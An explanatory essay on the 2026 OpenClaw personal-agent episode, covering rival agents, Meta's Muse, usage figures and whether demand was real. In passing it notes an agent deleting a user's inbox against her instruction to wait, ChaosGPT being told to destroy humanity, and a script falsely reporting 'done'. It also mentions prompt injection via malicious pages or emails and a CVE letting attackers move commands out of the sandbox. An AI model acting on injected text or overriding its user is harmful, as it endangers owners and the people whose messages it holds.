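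Delegation always requires some trust, but an employer can interview a human assistant before hiring one. A con artist also has to deceive human assistants one at a time, while an attacker can use a single malicious web page to try the same trick on every agent that reads it. The risk extends to people who never agreed to it, such as friends and customers whose messages are in the owner's inbox.

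Other informed users reduced the risk by giving the agent less access. In *Is OpenClaw Safe*, a user who had run the program since early February, and liked it, describes keeping it in a sandbox on a machine with no access to important work credentials. A measure of adoption would count this person as a satisfied user, but the agent can't do any job that needs those credentials. Security concerns limited how much work such users gave OpenClaw, even though they kept using it.

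## Rival projects and hosted agents

Owners can deal with OpenClaw's faults by keeping it away from important accounts or by switching to something else. By the autumn of 2026, other open-source projects offered similar agents with better-kept memory or stricter isolation, and Meta had released one that needed no installation. What people switched to helps to show whether they had wanted OpenClaw itself or just what it did. Those who replaced it with a similar agent still had work for an agent, while those who went back to a chatbot may never have had much.

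### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, which the New York lab Nous Research launched in February 2026, became OpenClaw's main open-source rival. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, the two programs mostly overlap. Hermes runs the same kind of agent loop, works with many models and about 20 messaging services, and uses the same SKILL.md format. The main differences are that Hermes writes its own skills and manages its memory differently.

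Most OpenClaw skills come from the owner or from ClawHub. Hermes writes its own after a task it judges successful, if the task took a long time or involved fixing an error. In the invoice example, suppose the owner points out that a German supplier is missing, and the agent finds the bill by searching for "Rechnung". Hermes could then save a skill with instructions to also search for "Rechnung", and the model could follow it the next month. In June, OpenClaw's developers announced Skill Workshop, their own feature for turning finished work into skills.

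The weak point is that the agent decides whether it succeeded. The first invoice script printed "done" even though it had missed the German bill. If nobody had noticed, Hermes might have saved the faulty search as a skill and repeated the mistake every month. The owner can correct a skill in a text editor, but only after noticing the error.

Skills also pile up, so a background system called Curator archives any that have gone unused for more than 90 days. A language model decides whether to keep, merge or archive the rest. Curator could archive a skill for a quarterly tax return a day or two before the owner needs it, though archiving only moves the skill to another folder.

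Hermes puts two memory files into the prompt, one for the user's preferences and one for workflows and lessons. Before adding a note, it checks whether the note is too vague or repeats an existing one. If the note would put the file over its length limit, Hermes merges related entries. It can also search a database of past conversations, or use an outside service such as Honcho, which updates a profile of the user's preferences and goals after every message.

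OpenClaw has similar files and a similar search, so the main difference is how the files are maintained. Better maintenance addresses owners' common complaint that they had to re-explain their circumstances every few days. The length limit also holds down the cost of each call, because the model rereads both files each time. But merging notes can lose detail, much as OpenClaw's summary left out Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

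Hermes doesn't solve the problem of cost and may make it worse, since some users complain that it uses tokens less efficiently. It makes extra model calls to review skills and, when the user sets a goal, to have a second model judge whether the agent has met it. If it hasn't, the agent continues until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of turns. Owners who repeat the same long job may save enough tokens through shorter runs to offset the extra calls, but those who ask for something different every day probably won't.

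### NanoClaw

NanoClaw addresses a different complaint, that OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. It is designed to run its agent inside a container. The agent starts with access to very little, and the owner has to add the folders and passwords it needs.

This makes it less dangerous for an owner to forget a step. If an OpenClaw owner never opens the sandbox settings, the agent can read every file its account can. Forgetting to give NanoClaw the mailbox password only makes an invoice job fail, which is annoying but harmless. Attackers could also use CVE-2026-25253 to move OpenClaw's commands out of the sandbox by changing a setting, but a program that only runs commands in a container has no such setting. A malicious email could still cause either program to misuse the mailbox.

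According to VentureBeat, worries about OpenClaw's isolation helped inspire NanoClaw. The publication judges that OpenClaw 2.0 increasingly addresses those worries, though not necessarily by default. That leaves NanoClaw's default settings as its main advantage, an important one because many people never change them.

### Whether owners switched

The best evidence that owners moved from OpenClaw to Hermes comes from OpenRouter, where OpenClaw's usage fell by 517 billion tokens a day between March and May while Hermes's rose by 616 billion. The match would be even closer if Hermes needed more tokens for the same work. If it needed a fifth more, a hypothetical figure, the work OpenClaw lost would take about 620 billion tokens a day on Hermes.

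But OpenRouter's public rankings give only totals for each app, so they don't show whether an owner uninstalled OpenClaw or kept it for messages and gave Hermes the long jobs. OpenRouter could probably tell, because it bills the accounts. The shared skill format makes either choice easy, since an owner can copy a folder of skills to Hermes and keep the original.

The timing doesn't help much either. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* dates the growth in interest to late April and May, when new releases made Hermes easier to use. Anthropic had restricted Claude subscriptions only weeks earlier, so some OpenClaw owners were already rebuilding their setups when Hermes began to look like a better alternative.

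If most of the tokens OpenClaw lost did go to Hermes, the heaviest users kept using an agent but had little loyalty to OpenClaw.

### What OpenClaw's developers did

OpenClaw's developers first worked on making setup easier. According to Rudolph, version 2.0 contained over 16,000 pull requests, roughly half of all the project had ever merged. The installer now begins with what is already on the computer, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a local model. The owner reaches a first conversation sooner and finishes the setup by talking to the agent. The rebuilt browser app opens on that conversation, so it looks more like ChatGPT than a control panel.

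All this makes the first hour easier. The owner still needs a machine that stays on, and somebody still has to look after it.

The other large addition lets several people work with one agent. While building the release, the developers wanted to hand tasks to one another, but a colleague who took over a task lost the agent's context for it. In a shared cloud session, the second person joins the existing conversation instead. The gateway can record who created the session and who sent each prompt, and the owner decides whether a colleague may read, suggest changes, work on drafts or take part directly. Steinberger wrote that harnesses running on one programmer's machine now "feel like relics of the past".

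Shared sessions will be more useful to a software team than to someone who wants help with email. Rudolph's household examples don't need them. In one, the agent watches an inbox for messages from a school and tells the parent about homework or coming events. In the other, a brother asks which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent finds the answer and replies. VentureBeat presented the release mainly as a pitch to companies.

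In June, The Information still described OpenClaw as a volunteer-managed project. By early August, the project had an American non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, with its first full-time staff. OpenClaw's announcement lists ten of them, six in engineering and four in operations. If each costs $150,000 a year, together they would cost $1.5 million, at least six times the annual rate Steinberger was spending on the project at the start of 2026.

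The money comes from donors. The announcement lists four, without amounts: OpenAI, Offline Holdings, the Lobster Computer Company and the University of Michigan, which gave the most. Michigan opened a research institute for agents in April (University of Michigan, *U-M launches Institute for Agentic Computing*, 2026) and drew nearly 3,000 registrants to an OpenClaw event in its basketball arena. Companies also contribute labor. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, and Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a dedicated OpenClaw team. Red Hat became a sponsor on September 9 (Watt, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, 2026).

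The foundation wants to be the "Switzerland of AI", neutral and open to any lab's models. That neutrality is harder to believe because OpenAI is a major donor and Steinberger, who leads OpenAI's Claw Labs team, still makes the technical decisions for OpenClaw. If OpenAI ever steered the project badly, the MIT license would let other people take the code and continue developing it, but they would have to pay their own developers.

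The announcement also cites 4.5 million "new claws" a week. That figure is close to Steinberger's record of 4.7 million and almost certainly counts downloads, not new agents.

Companies have been harder to win over than donors. On September 29, the foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, free software for running many agents under central control. It keeps different users' agents separate, records what they do, and lets a company substitute its own model, harness or sandbox. Lin (2026) admits in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, "the actual deployment of persistent agents remains limited", and that IT departments in most organizations ban such programs by default.

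Red Hat and OpenAI are among the companies piloting the enterprise project. RJ Marsan, an OpenAI engineer, praises an internal agent called Androidclaw that traces broken builds, writes fixes and answers bug reports in about 30 seconds. That is a real use, and the team can check the result. But OpenAI started the project and both companies fund the foundation, so their pilots are weak evidence of whether a bank or a hospital would want the software.

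### Meta's Muse

Mark Zuckerberg called OpenClaw's setup "pretty rough" on Meta's first-quarter earnings call (Claw Times, 2026). Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8.

The user signs up and writes to Muse in its own app or through WhatsApp. For each user, Meta's cloud runs a separate virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The agent has a browser there that the user can watch, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* lists booking travel, selling a car and lowering a bill among the jobs Meta advertises. Users choose which of their apps Muse connects to and can revoke that access later.

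Muse has a free version without advertising, and its paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, expects the "vast majority" of users to manage with the free version.

Meta had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure. Its main protection is Sentinel, a separate system that allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. A user can let Muse read mail but not send it, or limit a permission to one task, one purchase or a set period. To limit approval fatigue, Muse requires approval for sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

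OpenClaw offers similar controls, but the owner has to find them and turn them on. Sentinel would also have helped in a case like Yue's, provided it counted deleting an inbox as sensitive and the user hadn't already given permission.

Soon after Muse launched, critics pointed out that its SOUL.md, the file that defines an agent's personality and behavior, was nearly identical to OpenClaw's. Nat Friedman, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, confirmed that OpenClaw was a heavy inspiration and said his team had found elements of its design "exactly right", according to ClawBeat. OpenClaw's license allows commercial copying as long as the copyright notice is kept, so the dispute was largely about credit. The copying makes Muse a fairly good test of whether people want what OpenClaw does when someone else handles the installation.

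### How many people use it

Besides the 500,000 users in the first week, ClawBeat, summarizing The Decoder, reports over 250,000 daily active users and two million prompts. It calls this a faster start than ChatGPT's mobile app had.

Two million prompts from 500,000 people is an average of four each. Over seven days, that is about 286,000 prompts a day, barely more than one per daily user. Low numbers are unsurprising, since many people joined late in the week and a single prompt can start a long job. Still, the typical user had asked Muse for only a few things when the headlines appeared.

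*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Muse was then six weeks old. That is over three times OpenClaw's 3 million monthly users, an unsourced figure, and it strongly suggests that having to install an agent had been keeping people from using one.

Opening a free account is weaker evidence that someone found a use for the agent. It is also weaker evidence of how much they wanted one, because it takes far less effort than setting up OpenClaw. Meta can promote Muse inside apps that 3.64 billion people use every day. Veiga does not report how many account holders came back or how many paid.

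Meta's third-quarter results can't fill that gap. The quarter ended on September 30, so it included only 23 days of Muse. Even if 200,000 people, or 2 percent of October's accounts, had paid $20 a month for a full quarter, Meta would have earned $12 million, about 0.02 percent of its $64.6 billion revenue for the quarter.

AInauten, summarizing The Verge's test of Muse, reports that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but that Muse gathered far more personal information than the tester expected.

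### Amazon's block

Amazon stopped Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site less than two weeks after Muse launched. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta refused. Shoppers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message about unauthorized access (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents are next, according to TechSpot (2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*).

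Amazon's stated reasons have some merit, since an agent with a customer's login can order the wrong thing. Amazon also has a commercial reason for the block, because a shopper who sends Muse to find a stroller may never see Amazon's advertisements. Bishop describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce through Muse.

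An agent's usefulness therefore depends partly on companies that may gain nothing by giving it access. An OpenClaw agent on a home connection has a small advantage because websites are less likely to block it, but its owner could still lose accounts for using it. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

### Other companies' agents

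Muse has many competitors. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), which summarizes a September 20 Axios article, describes several consumer agents, and the foundation's announcement covers Microsoft's office product.

| Agent | What it does | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Scout | Runs always-on office agents with their own identities, using OpenClaw's technology | Announced at Microsoft's Build conference |
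| OpenAI's personal agent | Not yet public; OpenAI hired Steinberger to drive the work | Reportedly planned |
| Instinct | Connects to email, messages, screen, audio and location; has its own email addresses and makes phone calls | In the market by September |
| Grok Bot, from SpaceXAI | Runs continuously on a dedicated cloud computer and signs in to the user's apps | In the market by September |
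| Apple's Siri | Promises a better grasp of context and more abilities | Undergoing an AI overhaul |

Scout differs from the others because its users will be running OpenClaw's technology without having chosen OpenClaw. Microsoft also contributes its improvements back to the project. If products like this succeed, OpenClaw could become very important as a component while its own app remains niche.

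### What users trade

Moving from OpenClaw to a hosted agent such as Muse changes who does the work and who is in charge.

| | OpenClaw on the owner's machine | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Install the program, connect a model, keep a computer on | Create an account |
| Safety checks | The owner chooses them; the sandbox and approval prompts start off | Meta builds them in; the user grants permissions |
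| Data | Files stay at home, but prompts usually go to a model company | Meta runs both the machine and the model |
| Model | Almost any, including a local one | Meta's |
| Price | Tokens or an existing subscription | Free, $20 or $100 a month |

Hosted agents save users a lot of effort. Early in the year, Mac minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents, according to *Agents Unleashed*. A Muse user gets a separate machine without buying one, and Meta handles the updates. A hosted agent is probably safer against outside attackers for someone who would have left OpenClaw's sandbox off and skipped its patches. But a serious flaw at Meta could affect millions of people at once, while a careless OpenClaw owner mostly endangers one household and the people who write to it.

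The loss of privacy is harder to judge, since most OpenClaw owners were already sending their prompts to an outside company. Meta also runs the computer where Muse works, and it may use what people ask its models unless they turn that off. Meta planned to release a confidential version before the end of 2026, with encryption that only the user can unlock. Users also share other people's data with Muse. In one of Meta's examples, Muse plans a dinner party from what it remembers about friends' dietary restrictions, without asking those friends for permission.

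Control matters most when the company's interests conflict with the user's. When Anthropic blocked Steinberger's friend in Austria, he switched to MiniMax and kept the same agent. A Muse user who dislikes Meta's model or a new price has to start again somewhere else. Steinberger said in February that OpenClaw would remain a place for "people that want a way to own their data", and the foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules". The University of Michigan describes the OpenClaw events as part of a movement against depending on a few global companies.

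Even Steinberger has doubts about running agents on his own computer. ClawBeat reports that at a conference run by the internet company Cloudflare in October, he asked of his agents, "Why is this still using my computer?" He thought the work should perhaps all be in the cloud. Owners can keep control there too, because they can run OpenClaw on a rented server and still choose the model and edit the memory files. Many people who say they want a local agent may really want one they can inspect and take elsewhere.

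### What the investment shows

Many large companies are building personal agents, but that doesn't by itself show that people want them. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps. This forecast comes from the company selling Muse, and part of the revenue could come from merchants instead of users.

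A company can also invest sensibly in something that will probably fail. Suppose an agent costs $1 billion to build and would earn $10 billion if people took to it. Building it pays off, on average, if the chance of success is above 10 percent. The investment then shows only that the company puts the odds above one in ten, not that the customers exist. Meta has misjudged demand before. It renamed itself after the "metaverse" in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality without finding a mass audience.

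These companies also watch one another, so their conclusions aren't independent. Each has reason to fear that a rival's agent will come between it and its customers, and Amazon evidently fears this. Some backers profit whichever agent wins. For example, Jensen Huang, who said that every company needs "an OpenClaw strategy", runs NVIDIA, which sells the chips that agents run on.

Meta's decisions next year will be more informative than the launch, because by then it will know how many of those 10 million people came back and what they were willing to pay for.

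## Whether the episode was hype or a sign of lasting demand

Until Meta or a competitor publishes those figures, people can judge the OpenClaw episode only from public information, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Some think it was hype and that few people ever had a use for a personal agent. Others think many people want one but that OpenClaw was too difficult to keep using.

### Hype is different from popularity

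*Hype* means expectations that exceed what a product delivers. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) instead defines it as optimistic coverage designed to create excitement. That definition depends on intent, but sincere enthusiasts can raise expectations as much as marketers can, so it is better to test for hype by comparing what people expect with what the product does.

Popularity is the number of people who know or use a product. Writers often confuse it with hype. When Willison marvelled in February at OpenClaw's "level of hype", he mostly listed signs of popularity, such as stars and contributors. AI.com had hype but almost no users, because its Super Bowl commercial promoted an agent that nobody could use yet. Linux is used almost everywhere but has little hype, since few people expect it to change their lives.

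OpenClaw was hyped. The United Nations University essay *The Lobster in the Machine* placed it beside Linux, the first iPhone and ChatGPT when OpenClaw was only months old. In January, YouTube creators promised Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that the agent would be his "24/7 AI employee". He installed it with a single command, and in *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* he recalls that smooth start as the high point of his time with it.

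Newton's disappointment shows that the videos promised too much. He could still have wanted the assistant they described.

### Gartner's hype cycle

OpenClaw's rise and fall looks like the first half of the *hype cycle*, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. In its five stages, a breakthrough attracts publicity, expectations peak, projects fail and expectations sink into a "trough of disillusionment", people slowly learn what the technology is good for, and it settles into ordinary use. Gartner says this often takes three to five years, and that some technologies "fall off along the way".

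Anyone who trusts the curve can read a collapse as a sign of recovery to come. The way the curve is built shows why that is a mistake. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of agent software, describes it as the sum of two other curves. Hype, *H*, shoots up and dies away. Maturity, *M*, climbs slowly and levels off. Expectations at time *t* are then

*E*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) + *M*(*t*).

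Suppose hype contributes 90 points at the peak and maturity contributes 10. Some months later, hype is down to 5 and maturity is up to 15, for a total of 20. If maturity goes on to reach 60, the technology recovers. If it stays at 15, the total falls to 15 as the remaining hype fades. The two histories look identical until the trough, so nobody can tell from the peak and the fall which one is under way. Evidence for a recovery has to come from elsewhere, such as a better product or users who keep finding work for it.

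Researchers have had trouble confirming that technologies follow the hype curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that the literature had been "scarcely successful" in verifying it. *Modeling Hype* (2026) called the evidence mixed. Its simulations show that expectations, media attention and adoption can reinforce one another until expectations overshoot, but not how often this happens.

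The most favorable result comes from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). Most of the 151 emerging technologies in the study went through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. The Economist's *Free exchange* reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2024, using Gartner's own placements of technologies on the cycle and some further data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover.

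The Economist was extending a review by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, which appears in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to a summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that many technologies die out, while others advance "when nobody is looking". The studies may disagree partly because of how they track technologies. An analyst who places a technology on the curve every year will tend to move it along the curve, and a technology that drops off the chart is easy to leave out of the count.

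The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough of Gartner's hype cycle has about a four in ten chance of recovering. That is a reasonable starting guess for personal agents but a poor one for OpenClaw, because the hype cycle tracks technologies and OpenClaw is a single product. Personal agents could become ordinary household software even if OpenClaw remains a hobbyist's tool.

### Auto-GPT, three years earlier

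The closest precedent for OpenClaw is Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on March 30, 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. It broke the goals into smaller tasks and worked through them by searching the web, handling files and calling GPT-4 again. It soon became the top trending project on GitHub. A version called ChaosGPT drew attention to Auto-GPT, as Moltbook later did to OpenClaw. Somebody had instructed ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about people on Twitter.

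Auto-GPT was much worse at finishing tasks. Will Knight of Wired asked it for a public figure's email address, and it couldn't find the right one. It often got stuck repeating a task because it had no record that it had already done it.

Attention to Auto-GPT faded within months. Attention to OpenClaw faded at least as fast, with Google searches peaking in mid-March and dropping sharply in April. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023 and kept developing Auto-GPT after the craze ended, but good figures for how many people kept using it are hard to find. There is better usage data for OpenClaw, which was still using 488 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter ten months after its surge.

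| | Auto-GPT, spring 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model can take in | About 8,000 tokens with standard GPT-4 | Up to a million with Opus 5.5 | Better models |
| Long tasks | Often looped or wandered off | Often finishes, sometimes wrongly | Better models |
| Model cost of a 20-call task | $12.30 | $1.76, or $0.42 with caching | Cheaper models |
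| Memory | Mostly the task in hand | Files that last between conversations | Harness |
| How the user reaches it | A program in a developer's environment | Chat apps | Harness |
| What starts a run | The user | The user or a timer | Harness |

The cost row shows what the earlier example task, which reads 390,000 tokens and writes 10,000, would have cost at GPT-4's 2023 prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. This comparison is generous to GPT-4, because the conversation wouldn't have fit in its context window.

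Better models therefore explain most of the difference in whether agents finish a job, but the harness does more to explain why anyone would keep using one. Auto-GPT would finish far more tasks with a 2026 model, but it would still do nothing until someone typed in goals. OpenClaw would fail immediately if it ran on GPT-4, because its opening prompt of about 10,000 tokens wouldn't fit in the model's context window.

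The personal blog post *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* argues that OpenClaw and Auto-GPT followed the same pattern, in which cheap use set off a craze and higher costs ended it. Auto-GPT doesn't fit this pattern, because its users paid full price for GPT-4 from the first day. Its popularity is better evidence that people will get excited about an agent regardless of whether it is cheap or works.

### The argument that it was hype

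The case against lasting demand runs roughly like this:

1. Attention came from spectacle and fear of missing out.
2. Most people who installed OpenClaw found no lasting use for it.
3. Interest then collapsed.
4. So demand for personal agents was small.

Much evidence supports the first premise, including the lobster religion on Moltbook and the parents' group chats in China. Capelouto cites analysts who think observers overstated the Chinese public's excitement about AI. But how people heard of OpenClaw is weak evidence of what they did with it, since someone who tries a product because of hype can still use it for years.

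*OpenClaw Rise and Fall* also offers a rival explanation for the attention, calling the whole episode "a pricing event". A $200-a-month Claude subscription covered agent runs that would have cost more than five times as much at API prices. If that is right, people wanted to get work done cheaply, which is a better sign of demand than interest in a spectacle.

The subsidy mattered to heavy users, but it can't explain that much of the episode. Steinberger's prototype already ran through Claude Code in November, so subsidized access was available during the weeks when hardly anyone noticed the project. Searches also peaked about three weeks before Anthropic ended that access. On the day it ended, according to the same post, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT subscribers could run OpenClaw on their plans. The post's claim that the software "did not change" between February and April is wrong, because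 the project was putting out about three stable releases a week.

The second premise might be true, but nobody has the figures. It also groups together people who left for different reasons. One person might install OpenClaw, find no use for it and delete it. Another might need it to handle forty invoices a month but give up after the third broken update. Only the first case suggests that demand was small, and the Reddit complaints about setup and cost make it likely that many people left for reasons like the second.

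OpenClaw could still have many users even if most people who tried it quit. If a million people had installed it and 95 percent had quit, 50,000 would have remained, a respectable number for a free program that requires a terminal.

Searches, stars and press coverage fell, but a drop in searches doesn't necessarily mean a drop in use, because people mostly search for a product before they have it. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a 2023 dip in visits to generative AI sites, which the researchers it quotes suspected was due to university holidays. Traffic rose again as the companies released better models. OpenClaw's downloads and token counts also recovered from their spring lows. Still, ChatGPT's recovery is limited evidence that OpenClaw will last, because many products never recover from a dip and fewer people write about them.

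Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if what happened to OpenClaw also happened to every program of its kind. iFeng declared in July that OpenClaw's popularity was almost zero, but it also pointed out that every AI company had its own agent by then, so some of the people who had stopped using OpenClaw may have been using those instead.

People almost certainly expected too much of OpenClaw, but they may still want an agent that works.

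### The argument that it revealed latent demand

The opposite case uses much of the same history:

1. Users put up with high costs, a hard setup and serious risks.
2. When OpenClaw disappointed them, they moved to rivals.
3. Large companies copied the design.
4. So more people want personal agents than OpenClaw ever served.

Some articles infer demand from download counts with little other evidence. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) infers "substantial latent demand" from one week of downloads, many of which were probably updates.

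The weak point in the first premise is that users accepted the costs and risks, because people can only accept those they know about. Many owners learned how much they had spent on tokens only when the bill arrived, and a newcomer who had never heard of a terminal was unlikely to know that the sandbox was off. Others paid very little because they had a flat subscription or a free installation. Owners who got the bill, repaired the agent and kept using it are good evidence of demand, but nobody knows how many there are.

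Tech Buzz China argues that rising sales at the model companies Zhipu and MiniMax reflected real demand and that the rally in their shares was "not hype". It also estimates that an agent uses 10 to 50 times as much computing as an ordinary chat session. At the top of that range, a company's total computing use would nearly double if 2 percent of its chat users switched to agents, so sales can rise sharply because of a small number of people.

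The evidence that users moved to rivals has a similar limit. OpenRouter's token counts suggest that a lot of work moved from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent in the spring. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* looked at Google searches over a similar period and found that Hermes averaged 8 on an index where OpenClaw averaged 49. It concluded that casual users had left and only a committed technical minority had switched. Both could be right, since a committed minority can use most of the tokens. In that case, the switch shows that heavy users had a lasting need, but not that there were many of them.

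Some of the attention later moved to Hermes. By late August, Hermes was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week, compared with 800 for OpenClaw, according to Huxiu. Hermes's pace was still far below OpenClaw's in March.

Copying by large companies shows that they believe in assistants, but they have believed in them for a long time. ClawBeat's *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (2026), summarizing an essay in Spyglass, traces decades of failed attempts, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a 1980s concept, to Microsoft's Copilot. Supporters of the latent-demand argument can reply that the public wanted those assistants but the technology wasn't ready. The history fits that explanation as well as it fits the idea that technology companies keep overestimating how much help people want.

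Adoption of the products that copied OpenClaw is more useful evidence of demand. Ten million people opened accounts for Meta's Muse in six weeks. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's Codex, which borrowed several of OpenClaw's ideas, went from 5 million weekly users in June to 20 million active users in August. But OpenAI had added Codex to the ChatGPT desktop app in July, the two figures may not measure the same thing, and much Codex use is programming.

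The conclusion is probably true in a weak sense, because Muse has more accounts than any credible estimate of OpenClaw's users. That is unsurprising, since more people will want an agent that is free and takes a minute to set up than one that costs $112 a month and occasionally takes an evening to repair. The argument doesn't show how many people would pay what an agent costs to run.

### Whether early adopters say anything about ordinary users

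Whether early adopters' tolerance of OpenClaw at its worst is evidence of wider demand depends on why they tolerated it. Supporters of the latent-demand argument often take that tolerance to mean that ordinary users will surely want an easy version.

To an outsider, an owner who keeps an agent because it is useful can look the same as one who keeps it because they enjoy tinkering. Suppose an owner spends $40 a month on tokens and four hours a month on repairs. If the owner regards those hours as work worth $25 each, the agent costs $140 a month, and keeping it suggests that it is worth at least that much to them. If the owner enjoys the repairs and would pay $25 an hour to do them, they are worth $100, and the owner comes out $60 ahead even if the agent never does anything useful.

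Many early owners were closer to the second type. "Across the planet, everyone is tinkering," the technology writer Om Malik wrote in March. People who dislike tinkering but kept using their agents are better evidence of lasting demand. Small business owners in China whose agents checked supplier prices overnight are one example, but few such cases are on record.

Having enough tasks for an agent may matter as much for home users as it seemed to for Microsoft's engineers. MacStories wrote in January that OpenClaw could do "just about anything you can think of", but users have to come up with the tasks themselves. A freelancer has new invoices for the agent to handle every month, while a retiree who gets little email may run out of tasks in a week. Muse made setup easy, but its users averaged only about four prompts each in the first week.

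An agent that writes code could be worth more to ordinary users than to early adopters, once keeping it running no longer takes a programmer. A programmer who wants a script to pay for parking can write it without OpenClaw, but someone who can't program doesn't have that option.

### How the commentators did

In March, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT", according to daily.dev. He had a commercial interest in the prediction because NVIDIA sells the chips that agents run on. It has failed so far for OpenClaw, since public interest was already falling a few weeks later, but it looks better for personal agents in general after Muse's launch.

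Vanian (2026), in *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*, reported a different worry from the same week, that users would come to treat models as interchangeable. That hasn't happened to the extent people feared. According to Huxiu, Steinberger admitted in August that tuning OpenClaw closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake. If the models had been interchangeable, Anthropic's ban would have done him much less harm.

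John Battelle (2026), a co-founder of Wired, predicted on March 23 in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* that OpenClaw would end up like the early web, whose open tools "ruthlessly capital-efficient corporations" took over. He had been arguing since 2023 that open systems rarely win.

He was largely right about the mass market. Meta released Muse in September, and later that month OpenAI unveiled its own always-on agents, called Dots, according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026). But he was too quick to count OpenClaw as captured. OpenAI covers some of its costs and employs Steinberger, but its code is still open source. So is Hermes, the agent that used the most tokens on OpenRouter in November.

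In an April column in the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke predicted that the consumer craze in China would probably burn out, and that demand for tokens and use by companies would matter more. She had no product to sell, though columnists do benefit from arguing that everyone else is focused on the wrong thing. The craze did burn out, but that was easy to predict, because people were already paying to have OpenClaw removed when she wrote. Token use kept growing. Business use has been slower, and the OpenClaw project conceded in September that few organizations had deployed agents that run continuously. Thorbecke also called consumers' appetite the least important part of the story, which is harder to defend now that millions of them have signed up for Muse.

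When people declared OpenClaw dead in June, Peter Steinberger replied that the hype had died but use kept growing. He had more at stake in that claim than anyone. Downloads did set a record that summer, and OpenRouter's count more than tripled between May and November. However, neither figure shows how many people used OpenClaw, and use had fallen a long way before it grew. Steinberger also said he had stopped using OpenClaw for a time.

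On October 2, ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) summarized an essay by a Medium writer called Skeptical AI. The essay blamed security holes, token bills for jobs that a simple script could do, and large companies that had built the same abilities into their own products. ClawBeat's *The Rise and Fall of OpenClaw* (2026) followed a day later. Writers on Medium can earn money from readers, which may give them a reason to describe a plateau as a fall.

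The summary's explanation for the silence is sensible, and its complaint about scripts matches what some owners found. But it is wrong that version 2.0 stopped running commands directly on the owner's machine, because the sandbox is still off by default. The project also kept going after people stopped talking about it. The October release, described in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups, which are of interest mainly to people who already have data or settings they don't want to lose.
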